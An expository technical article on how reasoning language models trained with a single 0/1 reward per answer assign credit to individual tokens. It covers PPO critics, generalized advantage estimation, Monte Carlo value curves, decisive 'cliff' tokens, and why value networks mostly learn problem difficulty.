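# Value networks and whole-rollout comparison in chain-of-thought reinforcement learning with one reward per answer

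## How a reasoning model learns from one reward per answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries different actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards. AI developers use it to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before giving an answer. For mathematics, the model usually attempts a problem, and a program called a verifier checks the final answer but not the steps leading to it. The attempt earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

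There can be many of those steps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical attempt at about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages roughly 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, so one bit of feedback has to cover about 23,000 choices.

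### Text as a series of decisions

A reinforcement learning problem is defined by a state, an action, a transition rule, and a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, so it is deterministic, and the only randomness is in the choice of token. Each token gets a reward of 0 until the model emits the special token that ends its answer. The verifier then gives a reward of 0 or 1, called the outcome reward.

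A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to final answer. The policy is the language model, seen as a rule for choosing tokens. Given a prefix, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one.

Because transitions are deterministic, anyone can return to any earlier state of a rollout and continue from there by feeding the prefix back into the model. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) point out in *VinePPO* that typical reinforcement learning environments rarely allow this.

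### The policy gradient

Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, so as to raise the average reward J(θ) over problems and rollouts. The direction in which to move the weights is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$, $a_t$ is the token the policy chose there, and $T$ is the length of the rollout. The policy gave that token probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change to the parameters $\theta$ that would make the same choice more likely. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over problems and over rollouts from the current policy, estimated in practice from a batch of sampled rollouts. The weight $w_t$ scales the token's update, which makes the token more likely if $w_t$ is positive and less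 likely if it is negative.

The sum over tokens appears because the probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The transitions contribute nothing to the gradient because they don't depend on θ.

The methods in this field differ almost entirely in how they set $w_t$, the weight on each token. The simplest choice is the outcome reward $R$, the same for every token. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, failed rollouts have weight zero, so the model learns only from its successes.

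### Baseline, value and advantage

The standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each reward. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the baseline is 0.9, a success gets a weight of +0.1 and a failure gets −0.9. A surprising result therefore changes the model much more than a routine one.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient where it was, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the token under evaluation. At any prefix the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, whatever θ is. Their gradients therefore add up to 0, and so

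$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

Given a prefix, the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages to 0 over the tokens the model might sample, and it still averages to 0 when multiplied by any number that depends only on the prefix. Subtracting such a number, called a baseline, from the reward therefore adds no bias to the gradient estimate, and a good baseline removes a lot of noise.

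The natural baseline at a given prefix $s$ is its value $V(s)$, the expected reward if the current policy continues from $s$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, which occurs with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is $1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p$. So $V(s)$ is the probability that the policy ends with a correct answer.

This reading depends on leaving out discounting, the common practice in reinforcement learning of shrinking a reward for every step before it arrives. Over 10,000 tokens, a discount of 0.999 per token would shrink a reward of 1 to about 0.00005, and the value would mostly measure how much text was left to write. Work on language models normally sets the discount to 1. The reading also assumes that the reward includes nothing else. Older recipes often subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model (the KL penalty), but according to the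 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many adaptations for reasoning have switched it off.

The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. Formally it is the expected reward after choosing the token, minus the value of the prefix before it. Since the transition is deterministic and pays nothing along the way, the expected reward after the token is just the value of the longer prefix:

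$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For the last token, the actual reward $R$ replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. A token's advantage is thus how much it changes the chance of success.

In an example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, a problem asks for the ratio a/b, given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is a pure imaginary number. From the prompt alone, their model reached the right answer in about 40% of sampled continuations. The first step only said that the model would expand the product, and the success rate stayed at 0.4. The second step carried out the expansion, and the success rate rose to 1.0. The second step therefore has an advantage of 0.6, and the other four steps have an advantage of zero. This pattern seems to be common. On a sample of problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, most steps had an advantage at or near zero.

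The estimated chance of success can fall just as abruptly. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a response in which the false claim that x = 0 is an equation's only solution cut the estimate by 0.992.

The true advantages would be an excellent choice for $w_t$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this choice gives almost the lowest possible variance. But the true advantages are unknown, so they have to be estimated.

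### PPO and its two networks

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm that does this with a second neural network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO later became the standard way to train chatbots on human preferences.

One of its networks is the policy, and the other is the value network, or critic, which predicts the value of a prefix. For language models, developers usually start the critic as a copy of the fine-tuned model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The copy takes a lot of GPU memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the amount at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, including the optimizer's data.

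The critic trains on the same rollouts as the policy, by minimising its squared error:

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - R\right)^2$$

where φ stands for the critic's weights. Every prefix in a rollout has the same target, the final 0 or 1. That looks crude, since a prefix with a 30% chance of success never has 0.3 as its label. But squared error favours averages. If ten rollouts pass through one prefix and three of them succeed, the prediction with the smallest total error against three 1s and seven 0s is exactly 0.3. With enough data the critic would therefore converge on the true probabilities. They are moving targets, though, because the value belongs to the current policy and the policy changes with every update.

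PPO's other ingredient is a limit on how far each update can go. Rollouts are expensive to generate, so one wants to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps without a limit often changed the policy destructively. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the rollout was written, and maximises

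$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

averaged over tokens. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and "clip" forces the ratio into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.50. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards making it more likely until it reaches 0.60 and then goes flat, so the token exerts no further pull. If its advantage is negative, the push downwards stops at 0.40. The minimum keeps the limit one-sided: when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full gradient still applies and pulls it back.

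The clipped version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. The trained policies were tiny networks, very different from language models, but the clipped update carried over to language models almost unchanged.

### Generalized advantage estimation

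There is still a choice to make about how to turn the critic's predictions into advantages. One could trust the critic and take the change in its prediction at each token, or wait for the actual reward and use the critic only as a baseline. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues set out in their 2015 paper, covers both options and everything between them. Define the one-step change

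$$\delta_t = V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

with $\delta_T = R - V_\phi(s_T)$ at the last token. The estimate is then a weighted sum of the present change and all later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. (The original formula also contains a discount factor, which is 1 here.)

At λ = 1 every change counts fully. Each intermediate prediction then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, they all cancel, and what remains is

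$$\hat{A}_t = R - V_\phi(s_t),$$

the reward minus the predicted value. At λ = 0 only the first term survives, and $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t$, the change in predicted value from one token to the next. In between, a change that happens $l$ tokens later has weight $\lambda^l$, which fades quickly and causes trouble on long rollouts.

The complex-number problem shows what is at stake. Treat each step as a single action and suppose the critic predicts the success probabilities perfectly. For the correct rollout, the two settings give:

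| Step | Chance of success, before → after | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Announce the expansion | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2. Expand the product | 0.4 → 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3. Note that the real part must be 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Write 2a + 7b = 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Solve for a/b | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1 the first step gets a credit of 0.6 even though it didn't raise the chance of success. Over many rollouts this error averages out, because 40% of the rollouts that begin this way succeed and give the step +0.6, while the other 60% fail and give it −0.4. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. At λ = 0 the credit is right after a single rollout, but only because the critic's predictions were right. If the critic had predicted 0.3 after the expansion instead of 1.0, λ = 0 would have given the decisive step −0.1, and collecting more rollouts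 wouldn't have helped as long as that prediction stayed wrong. At λ = 1 the step would still have received 0.6.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, because an algorithm with biased estimates can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data. Setting λ = 1 removes the bias, however accurate the critic is.

The critic still matters at λ = 1. Wang and colleagues observe that the advantages of two neighbouring tokens then differ by exactly the change in predicted value between them. All tokens in a rollout share the same $R$, so any difference in their advantages comes from the critic. A critic that predicts a rise where the true value falls ranks the two tokens in the wrong order.

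### The credit-assignment problem

The credit-assignment problem is to work out which actions deserve credit for a delayed reward. The name goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961, though behavioural psychologists had described the same difficulty in animals as early as 1943. In a reasoning model, a correct rollout may contain false starts, a mistake that the model later caught, and pages of routine algebra, all of which receive the same outcome reward of 1.

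The outcome reward carries a little information about each step. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a model to find inputs that give a string function a required output. The model could derive the input from the function's structure, which rules out many candidates in one step, or guess whole inputs and eliminate them one at a time. Their analysis shows how rewarding only the final answer can favour derivation without step labels. On problems like those in training, the model used derivation 85% of the time, though it often fell back on guessing when the problems got harder. So the difficulty is mainly noise, and the practical question is how many rollouts it takes to average it out.

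A value and a process reward both attach a number to a partial solution, so they are easy to confuse. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain that a process reward measures whether a step already written is correct, while a value is a prediction of whether the current policy will reach the right answer from that point. The two can disagree because a model may recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

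Two families of methods learn from outcome rewards alone. One predicts a value for every token, as PPO does. The other uses no critic and compares whole rollouts. The policy attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward. RLOO and GRPO are the best-known versions. Han and Hu motivate this second approach by noting that per-token advantages are often hard to estimate because they require a value function over prefixes. The group average estimates only one value, that of the bare prompt, and serves as the baseline at every token. In the complex-number problem, with a group average of 0.4, all five steps of the correct rollout would get a weight of 0.6, including the three that came after the problem was practically solved.

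## Finding the point where right and wrong attempts part

Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, and its right and wrong attempts read almost alike until the final answer. At least two quite different things could explain this.

In Case A, every rollout contains the same 1,000-token derivation, which leads to two possible answers, such as two roots of an equation. The model can't determine which one is correct, so it picks one at random. The value is 0.5 at every prefix before the answer token, so the derivation tokens have zero advantage, and the answer token has an advantage of +0.5 if it is right or −0.5 if it is wrong.

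In Case B, half of the rollouts drop a minus sign at token 300. The value then moves from 0.5 to 0.9 if the model keeps the sign and to 0.1 if it drops it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the value stays there until the answer token. Apart from a few signs, the text after token 300 reads the same in both branches, so someone skimming the attempts would think they differ only at the answer.

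| | Case A | Case B, sign kept | Case B, sign lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before token 300 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of token 300 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Value from there to the answer token | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantage of a correct answer token | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer token | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

Half the rollouts get 1 and half get 0 in both cases, so outcome rewards alone don't distinguish them. But a value network that predicts 0.5 at every token is perfect in Case A and misses the most important step in Case B.

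Each token accounts for a measurable share of the variance in the reward. With a success rate of 0.5, that variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average squared advantages of all the tokens add up to this total, because each token's advantage averages to zero given what came before it, so the cross terms vanish. In Case A the answer token accounts for the whole 0.25. In Case B the minus sign at token 300 accounts for 0.4² = 0.16, or 64% of the variance, and the answer token accounts for the other 0.09.

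There is also a limit on which tokens can be decisive. The value of a prefix is the average of the values that follow each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the model picks a token with probability $q$, then

$$A = (1-q)\,(V_{\text{this token}} - V_{\text{other tokens}}),$$

where the last term is the average value after all the other tokens. Values lie between 0 and 1, so a token can't raise or lower the value by more than $1-q$. The minus sign had $q = 0.5$ and could have moved the value by up to 0.5. A token that the model picks 99% of the time can move it by at most 0.01, however important it looks on the page.

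### Measuring the value along a rollout

Since a language model can continue from any prefix, anyone with enough computing power can tell the two cases apart. Cut a rollout at several points, let the same policy write $K$ continuations from each cut, and count the successes:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{V(s)\,(1-V(s))}{K}}$$

This is the Monte Carlo value. In Case A, it stays at 0.5 along the rollout and jumps to 0 or 1 at the end. In Case B, it has a step at token 300.

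The standard error is largest when the value is 0.5. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per cut for their reference values, which keeps the standard error at or below about 0.03. A jump is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 64 continuations per estimate, that comes to 0.073, so a jump of 0.4 is more than five standard errors. With four continuations per estimate, it comes to 0.29, and the same jump could easily be noise.

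Cutting a rollout of $T$ tokens at every token, with $K$ continuations per cut, requires generating about $KT^2/2$ tokens. That is 32 million for the 1,000-token example with 64 continuations per cut. At DeepSeek-R1's average of 23,000 tokens, it would be 17 billion for a single rollout. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,610 rollouts by seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, using 4,047 GPU-hours.

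Most studies limit the number of cuts. Wang and colleagues cut each response at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations at each. This captures the net change in success probability between cuts but can miss rises and falls within that stretch. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for decisive tokens that repeatedly halves any segment over which the success probability changes by more than a threshold, until it reaches a single token. The search is guaranteed to find every such token only if the success probability moves more or less in one direction, which it often doesn't.

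Using the model's own uncertainty to choose where to cut takes less computation. Entropy measures this uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) compares cuts where entropy jumps sharply with cuts where it doesn't, using 16 new continuations from each. The continuations from the sharp jumps differed much more from one another in wording and in final answers. The limit of $1-q$ explains part of this, since a token can only be decisive where the model might well have written something else. Entropy is still only a hint about where to cut, because the model may split its probability between two phrasings that are equally likely to succeed.

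Zhang points out another weakness of the method: feeding the text of a prefix back into a model doesn't restore the exact state in which the model wrote the next token. During writing, the model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens. If it recomputes them from the text, the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. These tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and so change the rest of the continuation.

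Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect of re-feeding on grade-school word problems. At tokens where the model's top two candidates were close, Matteson sampled continuations after each candidate and took the difference in success rates as the chosen token's credit. Two identical runs from the stored state disagreed on whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 9 to 23% of these estimates. Re-feeding the text raised the disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between zero and a small credit, and reversals between positive and negative were rare.

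The errors were consistent with an average of zero, so re-feeding does little harm to a value curve built from many continuations or to an average over many rollouts. It matters more for a list of decisive tokens. With four continuations per candidate, the tokens Matteson selected after re-feeding overlapped by 68% with those selected from the stored state, while two runs from the stored state overlapped by 84%. With 16 continuations, the overlaps rose to 90% and 96%. Software that performs the additions in a fixed order eliminated the differences.

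### Where the value jumps

Case B describes ordinary mathematical reasoning fairly well. Kazemnejad and colleagues examined two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 1.1 billion. In both, most steps barely changed the chance of success, as in the complex-number problem.

They also found that Monte Carlo estimates with a fixed number of continuations became more accurate towards the end of a rollout. The error of such an estimate depends only on the value and shrinks as the value approaches 0 or 1. So the outcome of a typical rollout becomes more certain as it goes along. In Case A, the error would have stayed at its maximum until the last token.

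The nine-point measurements by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Besides the disastrous false claim about x = 0, they include a correct counting step, "Choose 2 of the remaining 4", that raised the chance of success by 0.430. These examples are hand-picked, but the same measurements covered 512 responses at each of five stages of training. For the model trained with ordinary PPO, the estimate changed over 47 to 68% of the stretches between neighbouring cuts. In the rest, the two estimates were exactly equal, which seldom happens with 128 continuations unless the value is close to 0 or 1. Of the changes, 60 to 68% were larger than one standard error, compared with roughly a third expected from noise alone. All these changes occurred in the first nine-tenths of the response, where the estimate would stay flat in Case A.

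Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, traced values for six models on the 2024 AIME, with 128 continuations per cut. They looked only at correct attempts at problems that the model sometimes failed. The value rose sharply within a short stretch of text in 36% to 62% of these attempts, depending on the model. It also dropped sharply in 5% of the attempts by the smallest Qwen2.5 model and in about 40% of those by Llama-3.1-70B and the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B, often because a promising approach led nowhere. For every model, the value climbed steadily in fewer than half of the attempts.

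Ko and colleagues report the closest real counterpart to the lost minus sign. The problem asks for the sum of the distinct prime factors of a number that works out to 1,092. Llama-3.1-8B started factoring it correctly but then wrote 2 × 2 × 7 where it needed 2 × 2 × 3. The chance of success fell sharply at that digit, and the model answered 22 instead of 25.

A cliff is a token at which the estimated success rate drops by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. To test whether cliffs cause failures, one experiment took wrong attempts that contained a cliff and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations that started just before the cliff token succeeded, compared with 23% of those that started just after it.

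Their total of 709 cliffs is too high, though. The model gave about 200 of these tokens a probability above 99%, and such a token can't lower the true value by more than 0.01. With 64 continuations per token, the test flags only drops of at least 0.18, so these cliffs must be false alarms, which are expected when a noisy test is repeated at every token of 1,610 rollouts. Consistent with this, removing the supposed cliff in the new continuations raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on grade-school problems only from 36% to 38%, although that is the average of just four attempts. When Ko and colleagues trained models to avoid particular cliffs, avoiding the ones at near-certain tokens also helped least.

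False alarms may also partly explain another of their results. When they compared success rates only every four tokens, they missed 59% of the cliffs. They attribute this to quick recoveries that hide a drop, but false alarms would disappear in the same way. The large effect for Llama-3.1-8B still holds, because they measured it with continuations they had not used to find the cliffs.

### Visible mistakes and turning points

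Jumps in value often don't coincide with visible mistakes, so even a careful reader can't find them all without sampling. In one attempt at an AIME problem, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the arithmetic error, a miscalculated 443. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to check its work, and its chance of success recovered to 0.80. Across the seven models, 32% of the attempts with at least one cliff still ended in the right answer. Values in real attempts vary more than in Case B, where they stay constant after token 300.

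A token can also make a correct answer less likely without being wrong itself. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* notes that the decisive tokens often lead the model to a less promising approach, such as a method it handles badly.

Steps that are hard for a model can look trivial to a person. Bachmann and colleagues describe a problem about a woman who walks at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop. A small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed, which most people would consider the hard part. Its chance of success rose only slightly, and most of its attempts from there still failed. Most of the rise came when it put the speed back into an equation to find the time spent in the shop.

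Conversely, a plain mistake may change nothing. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the first mistake in failed attempts at hard problems. More than 60% of the first mistakes came after the 50th step, where a step is a block of text between blank lines. So a failed attempt can contain a long stretch of sound work before the first mistake, though that mistake may not be what made the attempt fail.

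One test used 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuations from just before the first mistake succeeded 0.073% of the time, and continuations from just after it succeeded 0.071% of the time. The mistake barely lowered the value because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. Replacing the wrong step with a corrected one, which the model had written with a reference solution in view, raised the success rate to 1.56%. A better step therefore existed, but the model would hardly ever have found it alone. On problems this far beyond the model, the first mistake is a poor guide to where the value falls.

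*ACPO* (Xie, You and colleagues, 2026) paired right and wrong attempts at the same AIME problems and lined up the first substantive error in each wrong attempt with the corresponding passage in the right one. Entropy was similar in both before the error but clearly higher in the wrong attempts afterwards, so the model was less sure how to go on even though it hadn't yet reached an answer. Entropy doesn't measure success, and this was an average over many pairs, but in Case A there would be no difference before the answer token. The result suggests that the text after a mistake often contains usable evidence of it, well before the verifier checks the answer.

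### Attempts decided at the last moment

The outcome of some attempts stays uncertain until the end. Bachmann and colleagues counted correct attempts whose value stayed near zero for almost the whole text and then rose sharply. These made up 20% of the correct attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, between 5% and 10% for three other models, and none for Qwen3-32B, the larger of the two reasoning models. They were nearly always lucky guesses. In one, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without making progress, then gave the answer 80 and wrote that its work didn't support it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess has some chance of being correct.

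A lucky guess has the structure of Case A with worse odds. The derivation deserves no credit, and the answer token deserves nearly all of it. Whole-rollout rewards mislead most here, because they credit thousands of useless tokens for one lucky number. However, the percentages cover only correct attempts. When a model guesses wrong, a value near zero stays there, and no jump appears. None of these studies counted coin flips with even odds, like the one in Case A.

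*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) starts instead from attempts that had already found the right answer. The study interrupted a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it worked on MATH problems, asked for its answer, and kept 379 points where that answer was right. It then had the model continue reasoning four times from each point. All four continuations kept the right answer in 348 cases, and two or more lost it in only 13. Losses were much more common at the 12 points where the original attempt had gone on to end wrong. New continuations from those points kept the answer 48% of the time, compared with 98% elsewhere, so those prefixes already carried a higher risk of failure even though the model's answer at that point was correct. The sample favours easy problems, since the model had to find the answer within 2,048 tokens.

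*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a late rise in accuracy that seems to contradict this but is compatible with an outcome that was practically certain much earlier. Qwen2.5 models had to stop after each step of a grade-school problem and answer at once. They were right 14% of the time after two steps, 27% after three, and 56% only after the complete chain. These forced answers measure whether the model has finished the calculation, while the value measures how likely it is to finish correctly. In the complex-number problem, the value reaches 1.0 after the second step, with three more steps to go before the answer appears.

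In most of the attempts that researchers have measured, the chance of success changed well before the end, often at a single digit or at a choice of method that looks harmless. The attempts that diverge only at the answer are guesses and near-random choices made at the last moment, which seem to be a minority and to become rarer in stronger models. The measurements come almost entirely from mathematics and from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the token-by-token measurements come from rollouts of at most a few thousand tokens. It is hard to check whether the pattern holds in rollouts ten times as long, because sampling them takes so much compute. If it does, the information a value network needs is usually in the prefix, but it may be a single missing minus sign among thousands of correct tokens.

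## Why predicting a value for every token is hard

A value network has to learn to detect that missing minus sign from only the final reward of each rollout. With unlimited data, minimising the squared-error loss would bring its predictions to the true success probabilities. In practice, each rollout provides very little information, and the network can remove most of its error without following the reasoning. Some failures have simpler causes in the training recipe, such as a badly initialised critic or a final reward whose weight fades over a long rollout. The difficulties described here remain even with a good recipe.

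### Five million labels, one thousand outcomes

A batch of 1,000 rollouts, each 5,000 tokens long, has five million training targets, one for each prefix. But all the prefixes in a rollout have the same target, its final reward of 0 or 1, so the batch contains only 1,000 independent outcomes.

Averaging the copied labels within a rollout doesn't remove their noise. True values lie between 0 and 1, so the labels in a successful rollout are all at or above the true values, and those in a failed rollout are all at or below them. The errors within a rollout therefore have the same sign and cancel only across rollouts. If the policy succeeds half the time, 1,000 outcomes determine its success rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Five million independent outcomes would reduce the standard error to 0.02 percentage points.

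Unequal rollout lengths make the problem slightly worse. In the loss that Wang and colleagues give, every token in the batch counts equally, so longer rollouts count for more. If half the rollouts in a batch of 1,000 have 2,000 tokens and half have 8,000, the batch is equivalent to about 735 rollouts of equal length.

Almost every prefix is also unique. Attempts at the same problem soon differ in wording, so a prefix with a 30% chance of success usually occurs once, with a label of 0 or 1. The network can learn to predict 0.3 only by averaging over prefixes that it represents similarly, and two prefixes that differ by one minus sign are similar by most measures. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, argue that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and so blur the sharp drops in value that follow a single error. They offer no experiments,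 but an example from Wang and colleagues is consistent with their argument. The PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.036 at the false claim about x = 0, which cut the chance of success almost to zero.

Shared targets were already a problem before reasoning models, in the Go program AlphaGo, whose value network predicted the winner from a board position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the network was first trained on all the positions of complete games. Neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share an outcome, and the network memorised the outcomes. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and the errors became 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new games. Wins counted as +1 and losses as −1,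 so these errors are on a different scale from the ones below.

A language model would have to write 150 billion tokens to produce 30 million separate rollouts of 5,000 tokens each. Using each rollout only once takes less compute and stops a network from benefiting by memorising individual rollouts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, did this by training a critic with 4 billion parameters on 563,200 rollouts, with a single gradient step on each batch. Each rollout still supplies only one outcome, however.

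### How much a decisive token lowers the error

Suppose a network predicts $f(s)$ at a prefix whose true value is $V(s)$. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-f(s))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s)\,(1-V(s))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(V(s)-f(s))^2\right]$$

The value network's expected squared error at a prefix $s$ is the variance of the reward given $s$ plus the squared difference between the network's prediction and $V(s)$. There is no cross term because the reward averages to $V(s)$ for any given prefix. No predictor can remove the variance, but the squared difference is the network's own error.

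The law of total variance shows how much a good predictor can gain:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s)\,(1-V(s))\right] + \text{Var}(V(s))$$

A network that always predicts the average reward has an error of $\text{Var}(R)$, and a perfect one saves $\text{Var}(V(s))$.

In Case A, the random pick between two roots, the value is 0.5 at every prefix before the answer. $\text{Var}(V(s))$ is therefore zero, and no function of the prefix can get the expected squared error below 0.25. In Case B, the lost minus sign, the value after token 300 is either 0.9 or 0.1. A network that misses the effect of this decisive token and keeps predicting 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a perfect network has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Noticing the token therefore reduces the error by at most 0.16 at each later prefix.

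The training labels for this are noisy. One in ten rollouts that kept the sign gets a 0, and one in ten that lost it gets a 1. A handful of rollouts on each side would still separate 0.9 from 0.1 if the decisive token were already identified, but the network has to find the sign among thousands of other differences in wording. The decisive token will be somewhere else in the next problem, so the network has to learn to check algebra in general.

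Steps that change the value only slightly are much harder to learn, because the reduction in squared error from recognizing a step shrinks with the square of the change in value. If a choice of method moves the value from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45, recognizing it lowers the error by 0.0025, a sixty-fourth of the reduction for a step that moves the value to 0.9 or 0.1. Separating 0.55 from 0.45 by two standard errors takes about 200 rollouts for each method, even when the network already compares the right prefixes.

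How much a mistake affects the value network's loss also depends on where it occurs. In a 1,000-token rollout, the minus sign at token 300 affects 70% of the prefixes, so accounting for it lowers the average error by 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.112. At token 950, the same mistake affects only 5% of the prefixes, and accounting for it lowers the average error by 0.008. The token's advantage is the same in both places, so the loss only weakly trains the network to detect late mistakes, even though they matter just as much for updating the policy.

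### The pull towards problem difficulty

Real training sets contain some problems that the policy nearly always solves and others that it almost never solves. These differences in difficulty are large and visible in the prompt, and they affect the value at every token of every attempt.

Imagine a training set in which the policy always solves a third of the problems, never solves another third, and handles the rest as in Case B. All rollouts have 1,000 tokens. Leaving aside the moment when the answer appears, the average squared error is:

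| What the network predicts | Average squared error | Share of reward variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every token | 0.250 | 0% |
| The success rate of the problem | 0.083 | 67% |
| The same, adjusted after token 300 for the minus sign | 0.046 | 82% |

Learning how difficult the problems are removes 0.167 of the error, and following the reasoning removes another 0.037. A network can explain two-thirds of the variance without distinguishing between attempts at the same problem.

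These proportions are plausible. When Li and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 128 problems, only 46 problems had both right and wrong attempts. In the other 82, all eight attempts had the same outcome, so a value network had no difference between them to predict.

They then had their finished critic score these attempts at several points along the text. They measured how often a correct attempt scored above an incorrect one (the AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing), first over all attempts and then only between attempts at the same problem:

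| Tokens visible | AUC, all attempts | Within-problem AUC | Share of score variance that lies between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |

After 256 tokens, the critic was excellent at predicting success across problems but close to chance at predicting which attempt at the same problem would succeed. Its predictions almost entirely reflected the problem's difficulty. The low within-problem score isn't necessarily a fault in the critic, because attempts at the same problem may have nearly equal chances of success at that point. Li and colleagues didn't sample continuations from these prefixes to check.

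The order in which the critic learned supports the same conclusion. After 100 training steps, its AUC for complete rollouts was already 0.913 over all attempts, but only 0.608 between finished attempts at the same problem. By step 900, the AUC over all attempts had risen by 0.05 and the same-problem AUC by 0.15.

Large critics also learn how difficult problems are. *S3AC* (2026) reports that before the policy writes anything, a 35-billion-parameter critic makes predictions that track how success rates, measured from separate rollouts, differ between problems.

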